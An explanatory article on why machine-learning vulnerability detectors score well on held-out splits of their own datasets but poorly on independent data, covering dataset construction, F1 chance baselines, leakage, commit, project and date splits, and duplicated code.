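# Why vulnerability detectors score well on their own dataset and poorly on independent data

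## Learned vulnerability detectors and how they are usually scored

A vulnerability detector is a program that searches other programs for security flaws. Traditional detectors apply rules that experts wrote by hand, or run the program being checked and watch for misbehaviour. Learned detectors are machine-learning models that train on thousands of functions (named blocks of code), each labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable, and learn a statistical rule that separates the two groups. These models often score well on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but much worse on code collected separately. Much of this gap comes from how researchers assemble the datasets and compute the scores.

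### Vulnerabilities and their public records

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash a program, read private data or take control of a machine. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) uses a real case from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite as an example, and the C function below is a cut-down version of it.

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
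    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
        return -1;              /* not an even split */
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The function calculates the size of each piece when a program splits its input into equal parts. If the calling code passes zero for `num_splits`, the remainder operation on the second line divides by zero and the program crashes. Adding a line that rejects zero would fix the bug.

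This flaw has a public number, CVE-2021-29599. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list holds a numbered record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The US non-profit MITRE maintains a second list, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which covers types of mistake, such as dividing by zero (CWE-369) and reading past the end of a buffer (CWE-125). The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds a CWE type and a severity score to the CVE records. *CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) explains that when an open-source project repairs a vulnerability, the record also gains links to the project's repository and to the fixing commits, which are the recorded code changes that made the repair. Researchers can use these links to gather thousands of flawed functions and their repairs automatically.

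### From code to a yes or no

Most learned detectors classify one function at a time. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as binary classification, in which the model takes a function's source code and returns 1 if the function is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes the stages of this process. The model first converts the function into a list of numbers. Some models treat the code as a sequence of words and symbols, while others build a graph whose edges record, for example, which statement can run after which and where a variable got its value. A final layer then reduces the list to a single number *p* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the function is vulnerable. A threshold turns *p* into a label. If *p* = 0.62, the detector flags the function at a threshold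 of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

Training adjusts the model's parameters until the probabilities fit the labels. The usual penalty for one function with label *y* is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A vulnerable function (*y* = 1) adds about 0.11 to the total if it gets *p* = 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gets *p* = 0.1. The formula uses only the label and the probability, not the cause of the flaw, so predicting from any property of the code that tends to accompany the label lowers the loss.

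Judging a function in isolation also leaves out information. In the example above, all the code that calls `slice_size` might already reject zero, in which case no attacker could trigger the crash. Risse and colleagues examined 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable and found none that a reader could recognise as vulnerable from its code alone. A high score on functions like these therefore needs an explanation other than the detector identifying the flaw.

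Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven, ranging from 1.28 million to 220 million parameters. General-purpose language models differ in that a user can ask one whether a function is vulnerable without first training it on a vulnerability dataset.

### Seven datasets

Juliet is an artificial dataset that the US National Security Agency wrote to assess static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, according to the NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++*. Version 1.3 has 64,099 small test cases in C and C++ and, together with the Java part, covers more than 100 classes of error, by NIST's count.

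The other six use code from real open-source projects and take their labels from commits. For Devign, Zhou and colleagues searched the histories of four C projects for commits with security-related words in their messages. Four security researchers then spent 600 hours deciding which of those commits fixed a vulnerability, and each changed function received the same label as its commit. The team released the data for two of the projects, FFmpeg and QEMU.

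Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) built BigVul, described in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, by following the links in CVE records to code repositories and extracting the functions that fixing commits had changed, plus others that had not changed. It covers 3,754 vulnerabilities in 348 projects, though Chrome, Linux and Android supply 70% of the vulnerable functions. A tool that automates similar work for the whole NVD and many programming languages produced CVEfixes, whose first release covered 5,365 CVE records.

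For ReVeal, Chakraborty and colleagues collected security patches from the issue trackers of Chromium and Debian's Linux kernel. They labelled the old version of every changed function as vulnerable, and labelled the new version and all unchanged functions as clean. Chen and colleagues applied the same rule to build DiverseVul from 7,514 commits in 797 projects, which they found through two websites that track security issues. The rule takes little effort to apply, but when a fixing commit also changes functions that were never flawed, it wrongly labels their old versions as vulnerable.

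Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built PrimeVul to clean up this material. As described in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, they merged BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a similar collection called CrossVul, and removed duplicates. They then kept a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function that the fixing commit changed or if the NVD description pointed to it. A description counted if it named the function, or if it named the file and the commit changed no other function there.

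The datasets differ widely in prevalence, the share of functions labelled vulnerable. The table's Juliet figures come from *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025), and its Devign and CVEfixes figures come from Chen and colleagues. The rest come from the papers that introduced the datasets.

| Dataset | Functions | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 253,002 | 37% |
| Devign (released part) | 26,037 | 46% |
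| ReVeal | 18,169 | 9.2% |
| BigVul | 264,919 | 4.5% |
| CVEfixes (C and C++ part) | 168,089 | 5.3% |
| DiverseVul | 349,437 | 5.4% |
| PrimeVul | 235,768 | 3.0% |

These datasets circulate in different versions. Lu and Lagaisse, for example, use a version of BigVul with 188,636 functions. Devign and ReVeal are also the names of detection models that the same teams published with the datasets.

### Shuffle, split, train, test

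Suppose a researcher has 100,000 labelled functions, shuffles them, and assigns 70,000 to a training set, 15,000 to a validation set and 15,000 to a test set. The model fits its parameters on the training set. The researcher uses the validation set for tuning, such as choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, stop training their graph network once its F1 score on the validation set has not risen for 50 iterations in a row. Finally, the model labels the test functions, which were not used in training or tuning, and the published score measures how well its labels match the recorded ones.

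Papers split their data at random, but in different proportions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "bigvul"*, which describes an unofficial copy of BigVul on that data-sharing site, lists 150,908 functions for training, 33,049 for validation and 33,050 for testing. Chen and colleagues split their merged data 80/10/10. Zhou and colleagues describe only two parts, 75% for training and 25% for validation. The practice continues in *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (2026), whose experiments use only ReVeal, with 80% of it for training and 10% for testing.

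### Four scores and what guessing earns

Take a test set of 1,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and a detector that produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 60 | 40 |
| Not vulnerable | 60 | 840 |

Accuracy is the share of all functions that the detector labels correctly: (60 + 840) / 1,000 = 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, 60 / 120 = 0.50. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, 60 / 100 = 0.60. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

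F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.545

Somebody who labeled all 1,000 functions safe without reading them would have an accuracy of 0.90, since 900 of them are safe. To interpret any of the four scores, a reader therefore needs to know its chance level, which is the score of a guesser who ignores the code. Let π be the prevalence of vulnerable functions, and suppose the guesser flags a random fraction *q* of all functions. On average, the guesser's precision is then π, recall is *q*, and accuracy is *q*π + (1 − *q*)(1 − π). Substituting these values of precision and recall into the F1 formula gives 2π*q* / (π + *q*), which is largest when the guesser flags every function.

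| Guesser | Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 50% | 0.50 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.182 |
| Flips a coin | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Flags nothing | 10% | 0.90 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

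In a balanced set, marking every function vulnerable gives an accuracy of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.667. A detector with an F1 of 0.65 on such a set therefore has a lower F1 than one that marks everything vulnerable.

Zhou and colleagues report Devign's F1 score on each of their four projects. The highest is 0.850, on the Linux kernel, which they attribute to the kernel's good coding style. But 68% of the kernel functions in their data are labeled vulnerable, so flagging every function would already give an F1 of about 0.806. On Wireshark, where 32% are labeled vulnerable, Devign's F1 is 0.680, and flagging every function would give about 0.484. Devign therefore improves least over this baseline on the project where it scores highest, by about 0.04 on Linux compared with about 0.20 on Wireshark.

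A detector can have an F1 well above chance and still be impractical. Developers want a tool that misses few vulnerabilities and raises few false alarms. Ding and colleagues point out that almost all real code is safe, which makes it hard to keep false alarms to a tolerable number, and that F1 does not reflect this difficulty. They trained and tested CodeBERT, a language model for code with 125 million parameters, on BigVul, and its F1 was 0.629. When they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of safe functions, it missed 82% of the vulnerable ones. The best model that Chen and colleagues trained wrongly flagged about 3.5% of safe functions. At that rate, a project with 20,000 safe functions would have about 700 false alarms.

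### Self-testing and independent evaluation

Most research treats vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function. Risse and colleagues surveyed the leading software engineering and security conferences and journals from 2020 to 2024 and found 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection. 88% of them treat the task as function-level classification, as do 95% of those from 2024. 53 of the 81 papers use at least one of the same three datasets: 36 use BigVul, 36 use Devign and 22 use ReVeal. Flaws in a few datasets can therefore affect much of the literature.

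A survey covering a longer period found less uniformity. *SoK* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 frequently cited articles published between 2006 and 2024. Of these, 71 (89.9%) use yes-or-no classification, but only 52 apply it to whole functions. The rest of those 71 classify other units, such as single lines, files or entire projects. (The paper's introduction gives 89.9% as the share for function-level work, but its own table of articles does not support this.)

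Lu and Lagaisse observe that most studies also draw their training and test samples from the same historical dataset. Testing a detector on held-out data from the dataset that supplied its training examples is sometimes called self-testing, in-distribution testing or within-dataset testing. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2020 that such a test shows only how well a method fits its own dataset. Independent evaluation, also called out-of-distribution or cross-dataset testing, measures the detector on data collected separately from the training dataset. The generalisation gap is the self-testing score minus the score on independent data. A detector with an F1 of 0.65 on its own dataset and 0.20 on another has a gap of 0.45, though part of that may come from a difference in prevalence between the two test sets.

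## What a held-out split measures, and what splits by commit, project or date add

A random held-out score estimates how well a detector will do on new functions from the same source as its dataset. Suppose that source is the security fixes of 300 open-source C projects. Shuffling gives every collected function the same chance of landing in the test set, so the detector's accuracy there is, on average, its accuracy on new functions drawn from those fixes. This holds even if the detector relies on features unrelated to the flaws. But the test functions must be independent of the training functions, which shuffling doesn't guarantee. If the collection contains two copies of one function, or two functions that a single commit repaired in the same way, one may land in the training set and the other in the test set.

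### Leakage and change of distribution

Let *s* be a detector's self-testing accuracy, *n* its accuracy on new, uncopied code from the same source, and *i* its accuracy on independent data. The generalisation gap is then

*s* − *i* = (*s* − *n*) + (*n* − *i*)

The difference *s* − *n* is leakage, the increase in a detector's score from test items whose answers its training data partly reveals. The difference *n* − *i* is the effect of a change in distribution. With *s* = 0.90, *n* = 0.80 and *i* = 0.60, leakage accounts for 0.10 of the gap and the change in distribution for 0.20. The equation always holds because *n* cancels out, but *n* is hard to measure. Stricter splits are attempts to estimate it more accurately.

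Whether similarity between training and test code counts as leakage depends on where the detector will be used. A company that trains a detector on its own project's history and runs it on the same project can fairly benefit from familiar naming habits, but that familiarity inflates the score if the detector will run on projects outside its training data.

The distribution can change in several ways. The code may differ, as when a detector trained on an operating system kernel is tested on an image library. The prevalence of vulnerable functions may differ, which changes F1 even if the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A detector that catches 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 6.7% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.72 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.55 at 10% and 0.15 at 1%. Labels may also differ in meaning. For example, DiverseVul uses a broader labelling rule than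 PrimeVul.

Chance variation in the choice of test functions explains very little of the gap. The 95% margin around an accuracy *a* measured on *N* independent functions is about 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*). For 2,700 functions it is at most 1.9 percentage points, and 1.1 points if *a* = 0.9. Recall has a wider margin because only the vulnerable functions count. If 5% of the 2,700 are vulnerable, recall rests on 135 functions and its margin can reach 8 points, which is still small compared with falls of 20 or 40 points. Leakage can also inflate a score that has a narrow margin, because the margin measures the uncertainty in *s*, not the difference between *s* and *n*.

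### A theoretical bound

Learning theory offers a limit on how much worse a classifier can do after a change of distribution. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any rule *h* in a class of possible rules,

err_T(*h*) ≤ err_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

Here S is the source distribution that supplied the training data, T is the target distribution, and err is the share of items that the rule labels wrongly. The distance *d*(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single rule in the class can achieve.

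To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever *h* is wrong on T, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so err_T(*h*) is at most err_T(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement on T. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on S by at most ½ *d*(S, T). The rules can disagree on S only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_S(*h*) + err_S(*h*\*). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

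The bound is of little practical use for vulnerability detectors. Neural networks are flexible enough to tell one project's code from another's by its variable names alone. Some pair of networks may therefore disagree on almost all of S and almost none of T, which pushes ½ *d*(S, T) towards its maximum of 1. Even with a moderate distance term of 0.50, a source error of 0.10 and λ = 0.05, the bound allows a target error of 0.65, which is worse than random guessing. Calculating λ requires labelled target data, and λ grows when the two datasets label similar functions differently. Where flaws are rare, a detector can also have a low error while missing most of them.

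### Keeping each fix on one side

The least strict alternative to an ordinary split puts all the functions from one fix on the same side. In *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, Sejfia and colleagues (2024) showed how often ordinary splits fail to do this. They examined ReVeal, LineVul (a detector built on CodeBERT and trained on BigVul) and DeepWukong, which classifies program slices (sets of statements that depend on one another). In the ReVeal data, 22% of vulnerabilities span more than one function and account for 55% of the vulnerable functions. In LineVul's data, the shares are 37% and 75%.

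Random assignment often separates functions from the same fix. If each function has an 80% chance of going to training and a 20% chance of going to testing, two functions from one fix land on different sides with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For a fix with ten functions, the chance that both sides get at least one is 0.89. When Sejfia and colleagues ran ReVeal's splitting code 30 times, about 95% of the vulnerabilities with several functions had functions in both training and testing. In the other two datasets, 22% of DeepWukong's multi-part vulnerabilities and 36% of LineVul's had parts spread across the training, validation and test sets.

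Ding and colleagues found a commit in the emulator QEMU that repairs the same flaw in several functions in the same way. A random split had scattered these functions across the training and test sets, so a detector can get one right by matching it to another it was trained on. It would not have that help in real use, because the functions changed by one fix become public together. Ding and colleagues therefore kept all the functions from each commit in the same set when they split PrimeVul. The counts from Sejfia and colleagues show that the problem is common, but not how many points it adds to a score.

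Treating a fix as one unit also changes how detection is scored. Sejfia and colleagues counted a vulnerability as found only if the detector flagged every function involved. Under that rule, LineVul found 88% of vulnerabilities confined to one function and 62% of those spanning several. Much of this difference would be expected, since a detector that catches each function independently with probability 0.87 catches all three functions in a group of three only 66% of the time.

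Commits from the same project share helper functions, naming habits and authors, so splitting by commit leaves links between the training and test sets. If developers fixed a vulnerability in two commits, the split can also put one in each set. In the Devign data, Ding and colleagues found two commits that address the same CVE, and a training function from one was identical to a test function from the other.

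### Holding out whole projects

Splitting by project keeps all of a project's functions on the same side of the split, so a model is tested only on projects that were not in its training data. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) compared performance on familiar and unfamiliar projects. They set aside randomly chosen projects until they had at least 10,000 functions, then divided the remaining functions at random into 10,000 for testing, 10,000 for validation and about 158,000 for training. They tested each model on both the set-aside projects and the test functions from familiar projects. F1 was higher on the familiar projects, by 0.11 on average and at most 0.32. They suggest that the models may learn project-specific style or naming conventions, and they see a benefit in training a customised model for each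 project.

*Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) made the same comparison on BigVul. Its model, DeepDFA, learns from an analysis of where each variable in a function gets its value. The paper also combined DeepDFA with two language models for code.

| Model | F1, familiar projects | F1, unfamiliar projects | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 0.840 | 0.714 | 0.127 |
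| UniXcoder | 0.863 | 0.767 | 0.096 |
| DeepDFA | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.019 |
| DeepDFA + LineVul | 0.879 | 0.719 | 0.160 |
| DeepDFA + UniXcoder | 0.899 | 0.781 | 0.118 |

DeepDFA's performance drops least on unfamiliar projects, which fits the idea that data flow carries over between projects better than the code's wording does. The choice of split also affects the measured size of an improvement. Adding DeepDFA to LineVul raises F1 by 0.039 on familiar projects but by only 0.005 on unfamiliar ones.

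Chen and colleagues report the largest fall. They merged DiverseVul with five older datasets and held out 95 randomly chosen projects. CodeT5 Small, a 60-million-parameter language model, had an F1 of 0.451 on a random split of the merged data and 0.094 on the unseen projects. Part of the fall is due to the lower share of vulnerable functions in the unseen projects. The published precision, recall and false alarm rates imply a share of about 3.6% there, compared with about 7.9% in the random test set. If the model had kept its recall and false alarm rate, this difference would have lowered its F1 to about 0.35. The remaining fall of 0.25 reflects worse detection, as recall fell from 42.2% to 7.2%. Flagging every function in the unseen projects would give an F1 of about 0.07, compared with the model's 0.094.

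The model had also become less likely to flag any function, which could account for some of the lost recall. Chen and colleagues tried a variant whose training penalised missed vulnerabilities more heavily. On the unseen projects it wrongly flagged 3.2% of safe functions, close to the original model's 3.9% on the random split, but it caught only 17.5% of the vulnerable ones. Adding DiverseVul to the training data raised F1 on unseen projects for ten of the eleven models. CodeT5 Small's F1 rose by 0.014 on unseen projects but fell slightly on the random split, so a researcher who looked only at the random split would have concluded that the extra projects did not help this model.

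Random splits persist partly because they let researchers compare new scores with older ones. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives this reason for reusing DiverseVul's exact random split in one of its tests.

Holding out projects does not guarantee that the test code is new. Projects copy code from each other, and one project can appear under two names. For example, DiverseVul's list of its largest projects includes both "linux" and "linux-2.6", so a split by name could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The training and test code also come from the same years, and the same procedure labels both.

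### The VulGate study

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Context Matter*, report much smaller falls and call them a breakthrough in generalisation. Their dataset, VulGate, cleans and merges ten earlier collections and adds newer code. It has 236,663 functions from 792 projects, about half of them vulnerable, and includes many pairs of nearly identical functions with opposite labels. They trained CodeBERT and a version of UniXcoder on 80% of it, then tested the models on a held-out 10% and on three other datasets. The last column of the table gives the F1 a detector would get by flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from the class counts.

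| Test set | Vulnerable / other functions | CodeBERT F1 | UniXcoder F1 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulGate's own split | 11,726 / 11,941 | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.66 |
| PrimeVul, overlap removed | 7,422 / 7,164 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| Linux, 2024 and 2025 | 78 / 1,805 | 0.753 | 0.764 | 0.08 |
| Synthetic code | 150 / 150 | 0.173 | 0.648 | 0.67 |

The PrimeVul result is weak evidence of generalisation. PrimeVul is one of VulGate's sources, and removing overlapping samples does not remove other functions from the same projects or the same fixes. About half the functions in the test set are vulnerable, compared with 3% in PrimeVul's original mix, so the F1 scores on the two are not comparable. The test set has 7,422 vulnerable functions, but Ding and colleagues count only 6,968 in the whole of PrimeVul, so it is unclear what the test set contains.

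The Linux result is more impressive because UniXcoder reaches a precision of 94% even though few of the functions are vulnerable. Its recall of 64% is based on 78 functions, so the margin of error is about 11 points. But Linux also supplies much of the older data that VulGate merges, and VulGate includes code up to May 2025, so the test holds out neither the project nor the period. The synthetic functions, which the AI model Claude wrote and three security experts checked, come from no real project. On these, UniXcoder caught half of the vulnerable functions with few false alarms. CodeBERT caught 10%, and its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 51% of all functions correctly. The two models differ by only 0.03 on VulGate's own split, so this gap was barely visible there.

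### Training on older code and testing on newer

A deployed detector is trained on past vulnerabilities and used to find ones that nobody has reported yet. Lu and Lagaisse point out that good scores on random or project splits do not show that a detector can do this, and they collected a separate set of later vulnerabilities, VentiVul, to test it. The nearest equivalent within one dataset is to split by date. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues put the oldest 80% of commits in training, the next 10% in validation and the newest 10% in testing. This prevents what they call time travel, where a detector is trained on the repaired version of a function and then tested on the older, vulnerable version.

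Dates affect the labels as well. Jimenez, Rwemalika and Papadakis (2019), in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, drew attention to the assumption that every label is available at training time. Suppose a developer introduces a flaw in 2015 and somebody reports it in 2021. Anyone training a detector in 2020 would have labelled that function as clean. A researcher who assembles the dataset in 2022 can correct or drop the label before training, so the detector learns from more accurate labels than anyone had in 2020.

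In the ReVeal data, 15% of the vulnerable functions also appear with a non-vulnerable label, according to *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024), a study by a different team from the one that created ReVeal. This can happen when one fix leaves a function unchanged, so it is labeled non-vulnerable, and a later fix repairs it, so the same code is also labeled vulnerable.

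The Real-Vul dataset takes the ten BigVul projects with the most vulnerabilities and puts the oldest 80% of the vulnerable functions in training and the newest 20% in testing. For the video tool FFmpeg, training covers fixes from August 2013 to May 2018, and testing covers June 2018 to August 2019. All the other functions in each project's codebase serve as the non-vulnerable class. Four detectors had F1 scores up to 91 points lower on Real-Vul than on their original datasets.

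We can't confidently attribute much of that fall to dates, because the share of functions that are vulnerable also changed enormously. Real-Vul's test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions among more than 914,000, or 0.12%. A detector that catches 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would have an F1 of 0.90 if 5% of functions were vulnerable, but 0.30 if 0.12% were.

Prevalence in PrimeVul is almost the same in training (3.0%) and testing (2.7%), but the date split changes the mix of flaws. According to *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, writing past the end of a buffer (CWE-787) accounts for less than 7% of the training data and more than 16% of the test data. Mishandled exceptional conditions (CWE-703) rise from under 4% to over 10%. Such shifts also happen in real use, so a realistic test should include them, but they mean that a lower score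 on newer code is not due only to removing leakage. Splitting by date also leaves the same projects in both the training and test data. The date is usually that of the fix, so a "new" vulnerable function may contain code that is many years old.

### Comparing the splits on the same data

Two studies from 2026 apply several splits to one body of code. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) uses 8,065 vulnerable–patched pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, VulGate and TitanVul, with exact duplicates removed and both halves of each pair kept together. The 845 test pairs include ordinary held-out pairs, pairs from withheld projects, pairs whose CVE dates from 2024, and pairs whose type of repair did not occur in training. Half of the functions in every group are vulnerable and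 the labels follow the same rules, so a fall in scores between groups cannot be due to a change in prevalence or labelling.

CodeBERT, trained with an extra objective that pushes functions with opposite labels apart, labelled both functions correctly in 39.5% of ordinary pairs, 22.5% of pairs with new types of repair, 19.8% of pairs from later CVEs and 18.9% of pairs from unseen projects. Its accuracy on individual functions was 0.574 for later CVEs and 0.517 for unseen projects, barely above chance. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that a change of project lowers performance most. The drop from ordinary pairs is far larger than the sampling margin, but the ranking of later CVEs and unseen projects is less secure. Those groups contain only about 120 and 150 pairs, and the margin on the difference between their pair accuracies is roughly 8 points.

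The type of error also differed, with the model wrongly flagging 51% of the patched functions from unseen projects but missing 46% of the vulnerable functions from later CVEs. Ievtushenko and colleagues measured how far each test function was from its nearest training example in CodeBERT's internal representation. Functions from later CVEs were the farthest away on average, yet the model was more accurate on them than on unseen projects. Distance from the training data therefore does not reliably predict how much a particular change in the data will reduce accuracy.

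In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) compared ways of splitting 30,637 Java methods, 17% of them vulnerable, into training and test sets. For the date split, they trained models on vulnerabilities published before 2023 and tested them on those published from July 2023 onwards. For another split, they withheld whole families of flaw, such as cross-site scripting, from training. The table shows each model's F1 score.

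| Model | Random | Unseen projects | Later dates | Unseen flaw families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | not reported |

Every model scores highest on the random split, but the hardest split varies by model. DeepSeek-Coder's score barely drops on later dates but falls nearly to zero on unseen projects, while UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT do worst on later dates. CodeBERT's zeros are partly due to the 0.5 threshold, since no vulnerable method reached that probability. The date split puts 12,139 methods in the test set, which leaves at most about 18,500 for training and validation, so having less training data may explain some of the drop on that split.

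Szolnoki and Antal's data fit a loose dependence between methods from the same project better than the near-duplicates they blame for inflated scores on random splits. When they removed near-duplicates, defined as methods that share at least 80% of their content, the result was equivalent to the ordinary random split. There can therefore have been few near-duplicates, yet UniXcoder's score still fell by 0.148 when it was tested on unseen projects.

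## Duplicated code and correct answers from memory

Near-duplicates made little difference in Szolnoki and Antal's Java data, but some older datasets contain far more copied code. If a test function also appears in the training set, a detector can label it correctly from memory and still fail on new code. The effect on the score depends on how many test functions have such copies, whether the copies have the same label, and how well the detector does on the remaining functions.

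### How copies get into a dataset

Large projects maintain several releases at once. When Linux developers fix a flaw in the newest kernel, they often copy the fix into older supported versions, which is called backporting. Each backport is a separate commit to nearly the same function. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) note in *Beyond the Diff* that the NVD lists kernel fixes together with their backports, so a script that follows every link collects the function several times. They dropped backports from their dataset, VulSpot, whenever the main version of the kernel had a fix for the same CVE.

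Projects also share code. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) examines D2A, a dataset whose labels come from a static analysis tool's warnings. Two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, share an origin and much of their code. D2A can also repeat a function for each line that triggers a warning, and each distinct function has 57 duplicates on average.

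Duplicates also come from the usual way of collecting functions that no fix has changed, according to *BioDefect* (2026), a paper on faults in bioinformatics software. If a script saves every function in a file each time a fix touches that file, five fixes produce five copies of any function they all leave unchanged. AI coding tools add copies too. *LLMVul* (2026), which presents a dataset of AI-written functions, discarded 26.3% of the functions it extracted because the same AI suggestion appeared in several commits or forks.

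Some detectors create duplicates when they prepare code for the model. VulDeePecker, for example, cuts programs into slices and replaces variable names with placeholders such as VAR1, so two different functions can end up as the same input. Chakraborty and colleagues found that VulDeePecker's preparation raised the share of duplicates in the ReVeal data from 0.6% to 26%. A dataset with no duplicate source code can therefore still produce many duplicate inputs.

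Random splitting can then put copies of the same function in both the training and test sets. If a test function has one other copy in the data, an 80/10/10 split puts that copy in training with probability 0.8. With three other copies, the chance that at least one lands in training is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

### Exact copies, near-copies and opposite labels

The usual check for duplicates compares hashes, short codes computed from each function's text, so it misses copies that differ only in spacing. Another project's copy of `slice_size`, the TensorFlow Lite example, might use tabs instead of spaces, which changes the hash but not what the program does. Chen and colleagues used such a check on DiverseVul, yet Ding and colleagues found that 3.3% of the vulnerable test functions still had a copy in the training data, mainly because of differences in spacing.

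Near-copies differ in more than layout. For example, one may have a different name for `num_splits` or an extra line that writes to a log. The number of near-copies found depends on how much difference a researcher allows. Ouchebara and Dupont break each function into overlapping sequences of five words or symbols and count two functions as near-copies if they share at least 80% of these sequences. By this rule, 46,708 of VulSpot's 283,361 C and C++ functions have a near-copy elsewhere in the dataset.

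The closest match to a vulnerable function is often its own repaired version. The repaired `slice_size` has one extra line and the opposite label, so a detector that repeats the label of the most similar training function mislabels the vulnerable version. When Ouchebara and Dupont split VulSpot at random, 57% of the vulnerable C and C++ test functions had a near-copy in training, and for 50% it was their own repaired version. When they kept each commit's functions together, 16% still had a near-copy in training.

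Identical code can carry opposite labels, as it does in the ReVeal data. Croft and colleagues explain that this happens in Devign when the researchers who built the dataset identified a fix in one branch of a project but missed the same fix in another. According to Ouchebara and Dupont, labels can also conflict when developers withdraw a fix or copy a vulnerable function to a place where nobody repairs it. Croft and colleagues found such contradictions for about 0.1% of functions in BigVul and 0.9% in Devign, but 25% in Juliet and 47% in D2A. When labels conflict, memorising a training label can lower the score.

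### How common the copies are

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) counted repeated vulnerable–patched pairs in seven datasets. The table compares its results with those of two other teams, who each counted something different.

| Dataset | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in training (Ding and colleagues) | Functions with a same-label near-copy in the dataset (Croft and colleagues) | Repeated pairs (Li and colleagues) |
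|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 12.7% | 17.0% | 0.1% |
| CVEfixes | 18.9% | – | 54.0% |
| Devign | 0.6% | 10.1% | – |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% | – | 0.1% |
| PrimeVul | 0% | – | 0% |
| Juliet | – | 83.7% | – |
| D2A | – | 97.9% | – |

All three teams ignored differences in spacing. Ding and colleagues counted a function as copied if the same code appeared in training under either label, so some of their copies would mislead a detector. Li and colleagues were much stricter, counting a pair only if both its vulnerable and patched versions matched those of another pair.

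The two figures for CVEfixes can't come from the same data. If 54% of the pairs are redundant, then at least 54% have a copy in the dataset, and a training set with 80% of the data would contain copies of at least 43% of the test pairs. Ding and colleagues found only 18.9%, even with a looser definition of a copy. They followed Chen and colleagues' procedure, which used only the C and C++ part of CVEfixes, while Li and colleagues' version probably covers more languages.

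Datasets that researchers treat as separate also share copied functions. Li and colleagues found that about 3,280 of PrimeVul's pairs (69.8%) also appear in DiverseVul, one of PrimeVul's sources, where they make up 24% of the pairs. Testing a DiverseVul-trained detector on PrimeVul is therefore independent only if the researcher first removes the shared functions.

Merging datasets turns these overlaps into duplicates. *VulValidate* (2026), an audit of vulnerability labels, began with 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in collections that include BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. Only 30,980 were distinct, even though the comparison counted functions that differed only in spacing as distinct.

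### Unchanged functions in BigVul

Li and colleagues also report that 94.36% of the pairs in BigVul are "self-identical", meaning that the vulnerable and fixed versions are the same code. They list this as a type of duplication, but these pairs are almost certainly functions that no fix changed. BigVul records each function's text before and after a commit, so an unchanged function produces an identical pair.

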